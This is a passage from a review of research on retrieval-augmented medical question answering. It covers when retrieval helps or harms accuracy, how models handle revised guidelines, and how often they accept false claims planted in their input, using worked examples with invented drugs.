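Repeated search is for questions that no single search can answer. A model working as an agent searches, uses the results to decide what to look for next, and continues until it has enough to answer. For the man with double vision, a search on his symptoms could lead to a second search that links myasthenia gravis to ciprofloxacin. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026), a test built from reports of unusual cases, gave its collection to "deep research" models, which are designed to search this way. An agent can still stop too early or follow a wrong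 lead.

Masimov and colleagues use repeated search to check an answer after the model has written it. GPT-5.4 first answers from memory, and a second model splits the answer into separate claims. The program retrieves five passages for each claim about the guideline, and the second model labels the claim as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrites any refuted claims and the check repeats, for up to three rounds of correction. In ordinary RAG, it can be hard to tell which sentence is wrong and whether the search or the model caused the error. Checking each claim leaves a record of both. But the method checks only what the answer includes, so if the first draft leaves out the potassium test, the program won't search for it.

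A developer can also skip the search for passages and place a whole guideline in the model's input. This prevents the failures that come from cutting and ranking, such as a dose that loses its column heading or a relevant passage that comes seventh when the program keeps six. It could also help with comparisons. Lin and Du describe how their search failed on a question comparing treatments for two types of lung cancer, because the information was in separate branches of a flowchart and no single passage covered both.

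Supplying a whole guideline makes the input much longer. The guidelines in Lin and Du's collection average about 139 pages. Judging from the length of the pages their search returned, a typical guideline would have roughly 340,000 characters, about 100 times as many as the five passages their method supplies. Many current models accept inputs of that length, but processing them takes more time and money, and the model has to find one line about a dose among thousands of others. A person or program still has to pick the right guideline and check that it is the current edition.

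## Does retrieval make medical answers more accurate?

Retrieval can supply a fact that a model never learned, but it can also supply a passage about the wrong patient or from an outdated label. Researchers measure the net effect by asking a model the same questions with and without retrieved passages. The results range from large gains to small losses, and the largest gains tend to come from weaker models that search a small, well-chosen collection.

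### Favourable results

Some hospitals want to run a model on their own computers to keep patient data on site, but such models are usually small. Wada, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented generation elevates local LLM quality in radiology contrast media consultation*, tested whether retrieval could make up for the small size. They invented 100 consultations about iodinated contrast, a dye that makes blood vessels and organs easier to see on CT scans. Llama 3.2, with 11 billion parameters, answered each one with and without passages retrieved from a collection built for questions about contrast.

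A radiologist who did not know which model wrote each reply found hallucinations in 8% of Llama's replies without retrieval and in none with it. For a three-year-old weighing 15 kg, Llama without retrieval recommended a total dose of 5–10 mL. With retrieval, it calculated the dose from the child's weight and recommended 22.5–30 mL.

Retrieval reduced Llama's hallucinations, but finding none in 100 replies doesn't show that the true rate is zero. A model with a true rate of 3% would also produce none in 100 replies about one time in 20. Only one radiologist checked for hallucinations, and the team counted only dangerous misinformation. Wada and colleagues also tested three commercial models without retrieval (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku). None of them hallucinated either, and on average the radiologist ranked all three above Llama with retrieval. Retrieval should therefore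 be useful to a hospital that must keep its data in-house, but a hospital that could use a commercial model would have gained more by switching to one of these three.

In *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025) report that retrieval raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on a Swedish exam for doctors from 52.15% to 65.57%. They advise caution because, having built the benchmark, they knew what kinds of questions it contained and could add documents tailored to answer them. The result therefore shows that the right text can raise a score, but not that an ordinary search would find it.

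The two scores also appear to cover different sets of questions: 52.15% is 279 of the exam's 535 questions, while 65.57% is 320 of the 488 questions in the retrieval test. Even if the model with retrieval had gotten the other 47 questions wrong, it would have scored 59.8% on the full exam, so retrieval probably helped. But o3 scored 88% and GPT-4.1 scored 86% on the same exam without retrieval.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Liu, McCoy and Wright also favours retrieval, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.35 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.53). *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) cites this result in support of retrieval. If this ratio applied to accuracy, a model that was right 60% of the time would improve to about 67%, and one that was right 90% of the time would improve to about 92%, so it does not mean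 35% more correct answers. Individual models can also get worse even when the average improves.

*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies, 18 of which evaluated retrieval, and reported that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30–50%. At that rate, a model that hallucinated in 20% of its answers would still do so in 10–14%. The studies measured too many different things to pool, so 30–50% is a range of reported results. Basu and Huynh rated only 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, and their search ended in April 2025.

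### An expert evaluation of every stage

Most earlier studies checked only the final answers. Kim and colleagues had experts separately check the retrieved passages, the model's use of them, and the answers. One of their searches, for poison ivy, returned a comic-book character.

They used 100 questions that patients had sent to doctors online and 100 cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, a much smaller model with 8 billion parameters, answered every question with and without 16 retrieved passages, which produced 800 answers. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 separate judgements:

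- 30,800 on whether a passage supported a fact that the answer needed
- 26,032 on whether a reference in an answer matched a retrieved passage
- 15,970 on whether a statement in an answer was true
- 7,700 on whether an answer included a needed fact

The search performed poorly. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and for 31% of questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. The passages supported 33% of the must-have facts overall, with 26% for the exam cases and 40% for the patients' questions. The exam cases' long histories probably made the search harder.

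Retrieval made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual errors fell from 68% to 62%, and Llama's fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. The share of individual statements that were true fell by 1.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama. The share of must-have facts that the answers included fell by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 5.4 for Llama.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain, because a drop of six points is only 12 answers out of 200 and the experts agreed only moderately on what was true (0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). But both models scored lower with retrieval on every measure of factuality and completeness. They also lost accuracy on the full set of exam questions from which the team drew its 100 cases, with GPT-4o falling from 71.1% to 70.5% and Llama from 49.4% to 45.8%. This is good evidence that a standard search of a broad collection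 did not help these models.

The experts' labels suggest this happened because retrieved passages can lead a model to leave out facts it would otherwise include. When none of the 16 passages supported a must-have fact, Llama included the fact 51.3% of the time without retrieval but only 44.8% of the time with it. GPT-4o showed a smaller drop, from 64.2% to 62.1%.

Among facts that the search found and the model cited, the share included in the answer rose from 68.2% to 71.7% for GPT-4o and from 50.5% to 56.9% for Llama. That comparison is somewhat biased towards retrieval, because a model that cites a passage is more likely to have used the fact in it. The models also overlooked much of what the search found, with GPT-4o citing 49% of the relevant passages and Llama only 28%.

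Irrelevant passages could also change how the models interpreted a question. Someone asked how long this year's flu usually lasts. Both models correctly explained how long a person stays ill when they answered without retrieval, but with retrieval they described the length of the flu season, probably because the passages discussed flu trends across populations.

### What filtering and rewriting added

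Kim and colleagues then tested their two remedies, evidence filtering and query rewriting, on five sets of multiple-choice questions that were not used in the expert evaluation. The table shows Llama 3.1's accuracy with up to 32 retrieved passages.

| Question set | No retrieval | Standard retrieval | With filtering | With rewriting | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
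| MMLU | 73.8% | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.2% | 80.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.0% | 64.2% | 60.2% | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| MedMCQA | 52.8% | 62.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 13.6% | 18.0% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 21.8% |

With filtering and rewriting added to retrieval, Llama scored higher on all five sets than it did without retrieval, although the gain on MMLU-Pro could be due to chance. The two steps helped most on MedQA, where they turned a 3.6-point loss from standard retrieval into a 6.8-point gain. On MedMCQA, which had the largest total gain, standard retrieval alone accounted for 9.2 of the 12 points, so filtering and rewriting added only about 3.

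GPT-4o had less to gain from retrieval. It scored between 86% and 93% on MedQA, MMLU and MMLU-Pro without retrieval, and standard retrieval lowered its accuracy on all three, however many passages it received. Filtering and rewriting together did not raise its accuracy above the score without retrieval on any of them. They did help on the harder sets, by up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and 6.6 on MedXpertQA. These are the best results from six passage counts, so a developer who had to choose the number in advance might see a smaller gain.

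Neither remedy worked perfectly. After training on the experts' labels, the filter still rejected about a third of the relevant passages, and about 41% of the passages it kept were irrelevant. Rewriting raised the share of relevant passages from 13% to 32% on MedQA, but the filter judged which passages were relevant, so its errors affect these figures. Switching to keyword search or a newer embedding network did not solve the problem either, and no search method was best on all five sets.

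Both models date from 2024, and newer models may be better at ignoring useless passages. Newer models also answer more questions correctly without retrieval, which leaves fewer mistakes for retrieval to correct.

### A small test that people overread

In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025) tested language models on which dental patients need antibiotics to prevent a dangerous heart infection. The models could search the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline. GPT-4o's accuracy was 78.6%, the same as in the team's earlier results without retrieval, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were less accurate than they had been without it.

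Other researchers now cite this as a case of retrieval doing harm. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), for example, write in *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* that retrieval reduced the accuracy of two of the three models. Their average scores did fall, but neither drop was statistically significant. The test had only 28 true-or-false questions, each worth 3.6 percentage points, so it was too small to detect a moderate effect in either direction. When the original study began its instructions with "You are an experienced dentist", retrieval slightly raised the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini and lowered only Claude's, and none of those changes was significant either.

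Two features of the test may also have put retrieval at a disadvantage. The guideline gives much of its key information in tables, and the team split the guideline into chunks of about 1,000 characters, which can separate a dose from its column heading. The scoring also counted any expression of uncertainty as wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the team tested only with retrieval, scored 42.1%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss, possibly because it often replied that the passages were inconclusive. That might be the safest reply if the right table was missing.

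### GPT-5 with correct, searched and random abstracts

Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, controlled which text the model was given so they could separate search failures from reading failures. They had GPT-4o write a question from the abstract of each of 8,533 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for careful summaries of medical trials. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and "not enough evidence".

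Without any text to read, GPT-4o mini answered 60.3% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 67.8%. Giving GPT-4o mini the abstract each question came from raised its accuracy to 91.6%. Three abstracts from a search of PubMed, a database of medical research, raised it to 79.9%, and a random abstract lowered it to 58.1%. The search excluded the original review, so the task was harder than it would be with a real search, which might find a review that answers the question directly.

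Wang and Chen retested GPT-5 only on 500 questions it had originally got wrong. It got 79% of them right with the correct abstract, 23% with abstracts found by search, and 10% with a random abstract. A random abstract contains no useful information, so GPT-5 probably got that 10% right because its answers vary between attempts. Search therefore seems to have added about 13 percentage points beyond a second attempt alone.

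Wang and Chen estimate GPT-5's overall accuracy with searched abstracts at 75.2%. They get this by adding the corrected answers to the original score:

67.8% + 23% × 32.2% = 75.2%

This assumes GPT-5 would still get right every question it had originally answered correctly. Nobody tested that, because all 500 questions were ones it had got wrong. If the abstracts found by search made 11% of its right answers wrong, the whole gain would disappear. The 93.2% estimate with the correct abstract relies on the same assumption, though a correct abstract should make few right answers wrong.

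The experiment is still good evidence that GPT-5 can use the right text when given it, and that finding the text was the harder part. It also suggests that retrieval has the most room to help with questions from the least-cited reviews, since GPT-5 answered only 59.1% of those correctly, compared with 79.1% of questions from the most-cited reviews.

### Corrected answers and spoiled answers

A simple calculation can reconcile most of these results. Retrieval corrects some of a model's wrong answers and spoils some of its right ones. If a is the model's accuracy without retrieval, c is the share of wrong answers that retrieval corrects, and s is the share of right answers that it spoils, then

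change in accuracy = c × (1 − a) − s × a

Suppose retrieval corrects half of a model's wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. If the model is right 60% of the time without retrieval, then in every 100 answers, retrieval corrects 20 of the 40 wrong ones and makes 3 of the 60 right ones wrong, so accuracy rises by 17 percentage points. If the model is already right 95% of the time, retrieval corrects an average of 2.5 of the 5 wrong answers and makes 4.75 of the 95 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls by 2.25 points.

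The gain disappears when

a = c / (c + s)

which is about 91% in this example. A poor search lowers that point. If retrieval corrected only a quarter of the wrong answers and spoiled 10% of the right ones, it would start to do harm at about 71%. The model with 60% accuracy would gain only 4 points.

These rates are illustrative, and the real ones vary. Kim and colleagues found that standard retrieval lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, where it had scored 86.4% alone. Retrieval must therefore have corrected a share of the wrong answers less than about 6.4 times the share of right answers it spoiled. It also lowered Llama's accuracy on MedQA, where the model had scored only 67.2% alone. So even a weak model may not gain from retrieval if the search is bad enough.

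Both rates may also fall as models improve. A strong model's remaining mistakes are probably on harder questions, where the search is also more likely to fail, which would lower c. But a strong model may also recognise when a passage doesn't fit the patient, which would lower s. The calculation cannot show which change is larger, so each new model has to be tested separately.

Whether retrieval helps depends on how accurate the model already is on the kind of question being asked. A model may be right 95% of the time on exam questions that textbooks answer, but much less often on the dose of a rarely used drug. The same retrieval system could make that model's answers to common questions worse while improving its answers to rare ones.

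Accuracy also gives every answer equal weight. If retrieval corrected ten wrong answers about a drug's history but introduced errors into ten right answers about its dose, the score would stay the same while the advice became more dangerous. Researchers can detect this only by reporting corrected answers and new errors separately, along with the harm each error could cause.

### A paired test of newer models

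Vollmer and colleagues tested somewhat newer models in July 2026. They wrote 50 questions about oral cancer from a German clinical guideline and asked five models to answer them with and without passages from the guideline. The retrieval program combined keyword and vector search, re-ranked the best 20 passages and kept five. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the five models, compared each answer with a reference answer taken from the guideline. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged answers that contained hallucinations.

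| Model | Change in accuracy score | Answers with a hallucination, without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +0.94 | 36% | 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | +0.86 | 64% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.72 | 58% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.36 | 26% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | +0.30 | 28% | 4% |

The accuracy gains were not statistically significant for DeepSeek and GPT-5, which had less room to improve. But the hallucination rate fell sharply for all five models. An answer can get the main recommendation right and still include an invented number or another false detail, so retrieval may be worth using with a strong model even if it barely changes the accuracy score.

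The fall in hallucinations is the best evidence so far that retrieval helps a fairly recent model, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The judge compared every answer with the guideline that the models could read, so an answer that followed a different but reasonable guideline might have counted as a hallucination. In an earlier round, human reviewers flagged 1.3% of Mistral's answers without retrieval, far below the judge's 36%. In that round, a version of GPT-5 with access to the guideline hallucinated more often (7.3%) than three of the four models without it. The team relies on the later results, but the difference shows how much the rate depends on who is grading and how strictly.

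Retrieval also shortened the answers from an average of 484 words to 264, which left fewer chances for error. If every word were equally likely to introduce an error, the shorter length alone would lower the overall hallucination rate from 42% to about 26%. The judge found a rate of 4%, so length probably explains only part of the drop.

Vollmer and colleagues also had three specialists in mouth and jaw surgery score the answers. The team removed citations and other obvious clues to which answers had used retrieval, but the specialists still guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Their scores showed almost the same accuracy gain as the judge's, though they may have scored the answers with retrieval higher because they expected them to be better. Few earlier studies checked whether their graders could tell which answers had used retrieval, so the same bias may affect some of the favourable results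 in the reviews.

The conditions suited retrieval. The system had to search only one guideline, which contained the answer to every question. Many questions were about specific facts, such as how strongly the guideline recommends a treatment. The first five passages retrieved included the right section about 92% of the time. When the team gave DeepSeek the correct section directly, its accuracy score rose to 4.96 out of 5 and its answers contained no hallucinations.

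Other recent tests are less clear. *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models* (2025) compared 25 models, including GPT-5 and o3, on radiology questions and reported a consistent gain from a method that searches in several steps. Yuan and colleagues tested seven open models on 1,268 descriptions of epileptic seizures, asking which part of the brain each seizure came from. Their method retrieved similar cases with known answers and shuffled the order of the options. It raised the average score for six of the seven models, but the gain was significant for only one on the strictest statistical test.

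Retrieval can appear to help a model reason when the collection contains near-copies of the test questions. Yuan and colleagues also checked for this problem, which could inflate other results. They used a simple program that copied the answer from the most similar case, without a language model. It scored 55.7 out of 100, but only about 49 when it couldn't copy from cases in the same publication as the test case.

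GPT-5 was nearly a year old when Vollmer and colleagues tested it, and none of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026. Retrieval should help those models less on common questions. It is unknown whether they have also become better at ignoring bad passages.

### Which questions are worth a search

Retrieval is most likely to help when the model's own recall is weak. This applies to small models, as in the tests by Wada and colleagues and Vollmer and colleagues, and to strong models on rare subjects. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (2026) pooled 15 studies and found that models working alone gave the correct diagnosis first 35.4% of the time. Systems with extra help, including retrieval, agents and additional training, did so 52.5% of the time. The gap suggests room for improvement, but it doesn't show how much retrieval would provide, because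 the systems had different kinds of help and the studies used different cases and varied enormously in their results.

The case for retrieval is also strong when facts are new or recently revised. Before adding retrieval, Rewthamrongsris and colleagues found GPT-4o citing the 2007 version of the heart guideline. When the 2021 version was available to search, all ten models they tested identified it as current. Some of their answers were still wrong, but retrieval addressed a fault that better reasoning could not have fixed.

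The collection being searched matters at least as much as the model. Kim and colleagues searched a very broad collection and found nothing relevant for nearly a third of questions. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, searched a single educational website about heart failure, and their best method found an average of 93% of the right documents within the first seven results. This comparison favours the small collection, because Zhang and colleagues had a model write the questions from the website's own pages. Real patients would ask about things the site does not cover, and for those questions a small collection is useful only if the system can recognise that it has no answer.

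Kim and colleagues suggest that a system could search only when the model's knowledge seems insufficient. This would prevent retrieved text from making the model get questions wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly, but it depends on the model detecting gaps in its knowledge. A model with high confidence in belotrine's old dose would not search. It is probably safer to search every time for doses, guideline thresholds and other facts that people revise, and to rely on the model's confidence only for questions whose answers rarely change.

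## Do models follow the evidence they are given?

A model can answer wrongly even when a search finds the right text, as GPT-5 sometimes did with the correct abstract in Wang and Chen's test. The reasoning-engine argument assumes that a model will answer from the text in its input. A model may instead repeat what it learned in training, or adopt the text's main point and drop the conditions attached to it. It may also accept false text too readily.

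### When memory and text disagree

Suppose a model has learned the drug belotrine's old dose of 20 mg, but the new label in its input lists 10 mg. Its parameters make "20" more probable as the next token, and the label makes "10" more probable. No separate step determines which source the model follows unless its instructions or its own written reasoning address the conflict.

Leading models do well when the evidence they are given does not conflict. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), which tests models on sets of research abstracts, reports pass rates of 85% to 95% when the abstracts agree or complement one another.

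An early experiment on conflicts, by Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, used 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses. Six models answered each question from memory and then with a document in view. The team altered the answer in some of the documents by a known amount, for example by multiplying a dose by anything from 0.1 to 10. They measured two opposite errors:

- Context bias is the probability of a wrong answer when the document is wrong and the model's memory is right.
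- Prior bias is the probability of a wrong answer when the document is right and the model's memory is wrong.

Context bias was by far the larger problem. When the document was wrong and the model's memory was right, GPT-4o adopted the document's false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. When only the document was right, both models used it about 90% of the time and kept their own wrong answer about 4% of the time. These figures cover sports records and place names as well as doses, but they suggest that models from 2024 usually followed the text, whether or not it was correct.

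The models were better at rejecting absurd values than plausible wrong ones. The team's reference site listed the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory and 30 mg when given the real document. When the dose in the document was changed to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg, but when the dose was changed to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. Such a model would catch a typing error that added a zero to a dose, but it could repeat a dose that was 50% too high.

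Models also adopted the document's answer less often when they gave a higher probability to their own. This is useful when the document is wrong, but it is a concern when guidelines have been revised, because a model may be most confident about the old advice.

### Real guideline revisions

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models on real revisions to clinical guidelines instead of altered documents. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 changes between earlier and later editions. These fall into 12 types, including new doses, new thresholds, and wider or narrower groups of eligible patients. GPT-5 extracted the changes from pairs of guidelines, then checked each one against the full texts in a separate step.

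The study had three conditions:

- With full evidence, the model received the topic, the old recommendation with its year, and an excerpt from the new guideline.
- In the prior-only condition, it received the topic and the old recommendation.
- In the closed-book condition, it received only the topic.

Zeng and colleagues report accuracy only for the full-evidence condition. Their results therefore show how well models use a new guideline, but not how many of the revisions the models could have stated correctly without the excerpt, or how much the excerpt improved accuracy.

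GPT-5 graded each answer in three ways. An answer "recognised" the revision if it reflected the direction or meaning of the change. It was clinically correct if it was consistent with the new recommendation. It "fully incorporated" the revision only if it included every clinically important part, such as the eligibility criteria, the dose and the strength of the recommendation. The table gives results for seven of the 14 models.

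| Model | Recognised the revision | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Clinical correctness matters more to a patient than the gap between the first and last columns, which Zeng and colleagues emphasise. Even with the relevant part of the new guideline in its input, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model they tested, gave a clinically wrong answer for 8.4% of revisions. The gap, which was 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol, is also a poor measure of progress, because it stays the same if a model improves equally at recognising revisions and at incorporating them. Qwen3-32B was better than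 the smaller Qwen3-4B at both, by roughly the same amount.

Some features of the test may make the models look worse than they are. The instructions asked for a concise recommendation, which could encourage a model to leave out conditions. Longer recommendations were harder to reproduce in full. For Qwen3-4B, each increase of one standard deviation in length roughly halved the odds that the model fully incorporated the recommendation. GPT-5 also checked the revisions against whole guidelines, while the models saw only excerpts, so some excerpts may have lacked details needed to pass the check.

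### What the clinicians found

Two surgeons checked 300 of the answers without seeing GPT-5's grades and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that 277 answers recognised the revision, 156 fully incorporated it, and 238 were clinically correct. GPT-5 had graded 57.3% of the same answers as fully incorporating the revision, compared with the surgeons' 52.0%.

Of the 144 answers that did not fully incorporate the revision, 61 (42%) were clinically wrong. The other 83 were incomplete but consistent with the new guidance. Only one of the 156 complete answers was clinically wrong. The sample included 50 cases added to give more weight to certain kinds of revision, and most of the answers came from the main analysis of Qwen3-4B, a small model. However, the proportion is similar for GPT-5.6 Sol, with about 38% of incomplete answers wrong, assuming all of its complete answers were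 correct.

An incomplete answer is not always an error because guidelines contain details of very different importance. An answer might omit that a recommendation has changed from "weak" to "strong" and still lead a doctor to prescribe the right drug. Whether an omission is dangerous can also depend on the patient, as an invented example shows:

- **Old guideline:** Offer dresovane to adults with chronic kidney disease.
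- **New guideline:** Offer belotrine instead of dresovane to adults with chronic kidney disease, but only if their blood potassium is below 5.0 mmol/L.
- **Model's answer:** Adults with chronic kidney disease should now take belotrine instead of dresovane.

The answer reflects the revised guideline, names the new drug and includes no outdated advice, but it omits the new limit on who is eligible. A woman with a potassium level of 4.2 would still get the right drug, while a man with a level of 5.4 would get one that the guideline rules out for him, and it could harm him if belotrine raises potassium. A grader who checked only for the new drug would give the answer full marks.

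### Telling the model to prefer the new evidence

If models fail because they give too much weight to old advice, telling them to prefer the new advice should help. Zeng and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-4B on all 1,709 revisions. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, the share that mixed incompatible old and new advice fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. But the share that fully incorporated the new advice rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the gap between recognition and full incorporation did not close.

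The original error rates help to explain this result. About 41% of Qwen3-4B's answers were incomplete, but only 5.9% kept outdated content, so an instruction that removed all the old advice would still have left most of the incomplete answers incomplete. In the example above, the model already follows the new guideline but is not thorough enough. An instruction to list every condition on eligibility might help more, though Zeng and colleagues did not test one.

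Outdated content still appeared in about 11% of answers when a guideline changed the strength of a recommendation or widened the eligible group, and in 9% when it narrowed the group, compared with 3% when it added something new. Adding a recommendation may be easier for a model than editing one. The input included the old recommendation, so the old advice in these answers did not necessarily come from the model's memory. ChronoEvo is good evidence that models update advice incompletely, but weaker evidence about whether stored knowledge is the cause.

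### Older and newer guidance

A search often returns several editions of a guideline, and the model must work out which one applies. To test this, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built TempoMed-Bench, a benchmark of 721 multiple-choice questions, in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. Each question offers the newer recommendation, the older one, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know". ChronoEvo draws on the same collection of guidelines.

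One question describes a Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver. Under the 2022 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity, she is not obese because her BMI is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline, her waist measurement and illnesses support a diagnosis of clinical obesity. The correct answer therefore depends on which guideline year is given in the question.

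When models answered from memory, their accuracy on the older guidance was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the newer guidance. When asked about the newer guideline, GPT-5 chose the outdated option only about 15% of the time. These results seem to conflict with the idea that models tend to give outdated advice, but the newer option may sometimes be easier to pick without knowing the guideline. In one published question, about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the newer option is the longest and most thorough-sounding.

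Guan and colleagues also tested whether models can identify when advice changed. For every year from 2000 to 2026, they asked a model whether it agreed with an old recommendation and with the new one that replaced it. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at about the right date in fewer than 4% of cases. The test is strict, because a few stray answers among the 54 could make a model fail, but the result suggests that a system should include each document's date in the input rather than rely on the model to recall it.

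Repeated search helped less than one might expect. The team tested two systems that let a model choose its own searches, ToolUniverse and Biomni.

| Model | Search system | Newer guidance | Older guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | None | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | None | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
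| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The largest gain was 14 points, for GPT-5 with ToolUniverse on older guidance, but GPT-5 still got nearly half of those answers wrong. Biomni made GPT-5 slightly worse on newer guidance.

Some of these failures probably happened because the system did not find the right passage. Guan and colleagues describe a case in which the system found the correct guideline on a tumour of the digestive tract and still answered wrongly. They blame conflicting material from a general web search. But the search record shows that the system fetched the guideline's abstract, which does not contain the follow-up schedule the question was about, so the model may not have seen the schedule.

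### False details planted in the question

A model that follows its input closely will also follow mistakes in it. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote 300 medical queries that each contained one invented detail, such as a blood test for "serum neurostatin". Six chatbots accepted or elaborated on the invention in 50% to 82% of cases, according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. One reply described the non-existent "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food. Omar said in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation* that a one-line warning in the prompt cut these errors dramatically.

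False claims about real medicine are more worrying than invented disease names, which give a model little to reason about. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) added one such claim to each of 10,932 medical questions, always to support a particular wrong answer. Average accuracy across 11 model set-ups fell from 71.1% to 38.0%, and the models changed about half of their originally correct answers.

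Models gave up a correct answer far less often when the false claim appeared as the patient's own belief (18.5%) than when it seemed to come from an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note (69.5%), or had no stated source (65.2%). Eyal Klang, who co-authored a later study with Omar, warns in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* that a model can repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care.

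Models can still accept a patient's mistaken belief when it is built into a question. For example, someone might ask why belotrine is safe in pregnancy instead of whether it is. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false assumptions in questions about health, science and general knowledge. The reasoning models were only slightly more accurate than models that answer without reasoning first.

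More reasoning did not reliably protect models in Zhou and colleagues' test either. A model can reason carefully from a false rule and still reach a false conclusion. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 abandoned fewer correct answers (36.1% instead of 39.6%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned more (65.0% instead of 61.7%).

A false claim can mislead a model without any supporting detail. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) compared invented medical evidence with a bare statement that a certain option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 21% of the time with the invented evidence and 49% with the bare statement. The exam format may explain part of the difference, because a statement that an option is correct looks like an answer key, which a patient's question would rarely contain.

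Zhou and colleagues had a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers review 89 responses to questions with planted false claims. In 34 of them (38%), the model adopted the claim and gave a wrong answer that could cause serious harm. This percentage does not apply to the whole test, because the reviewed sample had a much higher share of wrong answers (at least 75 of 89) than the full results.

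### Following the text and questioning it

ChronoEvo rewards a model for changing its answer when a new guideline contradicts the old one, while Zhou and colleagues' test penalises it for doing so when a fake guideline contradicts its existing knowledge. Real and fake guidelines can look much the same, so a model that always followed the guideline it was given would fail Zhou and colleagues' test, and one that always relied on its memory would fail ChronoEvo.

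*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on claims that should be easy to reject on medical knowledge alone. It used reports of real clinical trials, but replaced the treatment with something else, such as heroin, a bowling ball or a made-up word. Nine models mostly reported the results as if the trials were genuine. One suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, absorbable material. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, the models answered "uncertain" at most 13 percentage points more often than for the real treatments. But many of the questions asked what the given studies showed, so a literal answer was not necessarily an endorsement. Most of the models were also small or are now old. The result is better evidence that models don't volunteer a warning than that they would recommend these treatments to patients.

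Supplying correct evidence alongside the false claim helps considerably. When Zhou and colleagues gave models a true statement for the right answer and false ones for all the others, average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no added text. Search had a similar effect for a strong model. On the hardest set of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned 81.5% of its correct answers after a false claim without search and 16.1% with it. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still abandoned 40.7% with search. Warning that the added text might be false lowered the rate by only 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models tested.

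A developer can also tell the model where a text came from, which the model can't otherwise determine. The program that builds the input could mark whether it fetched a drug label from the regulator or a user pasted in text presented as one, and instruct the model to check any pasted dose against the fetched label. The model would then have a reason to accept belotrine's new dose from the regulator and to question the same kind of statement from an unknown source.

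## Can the sources and citations be trusted?

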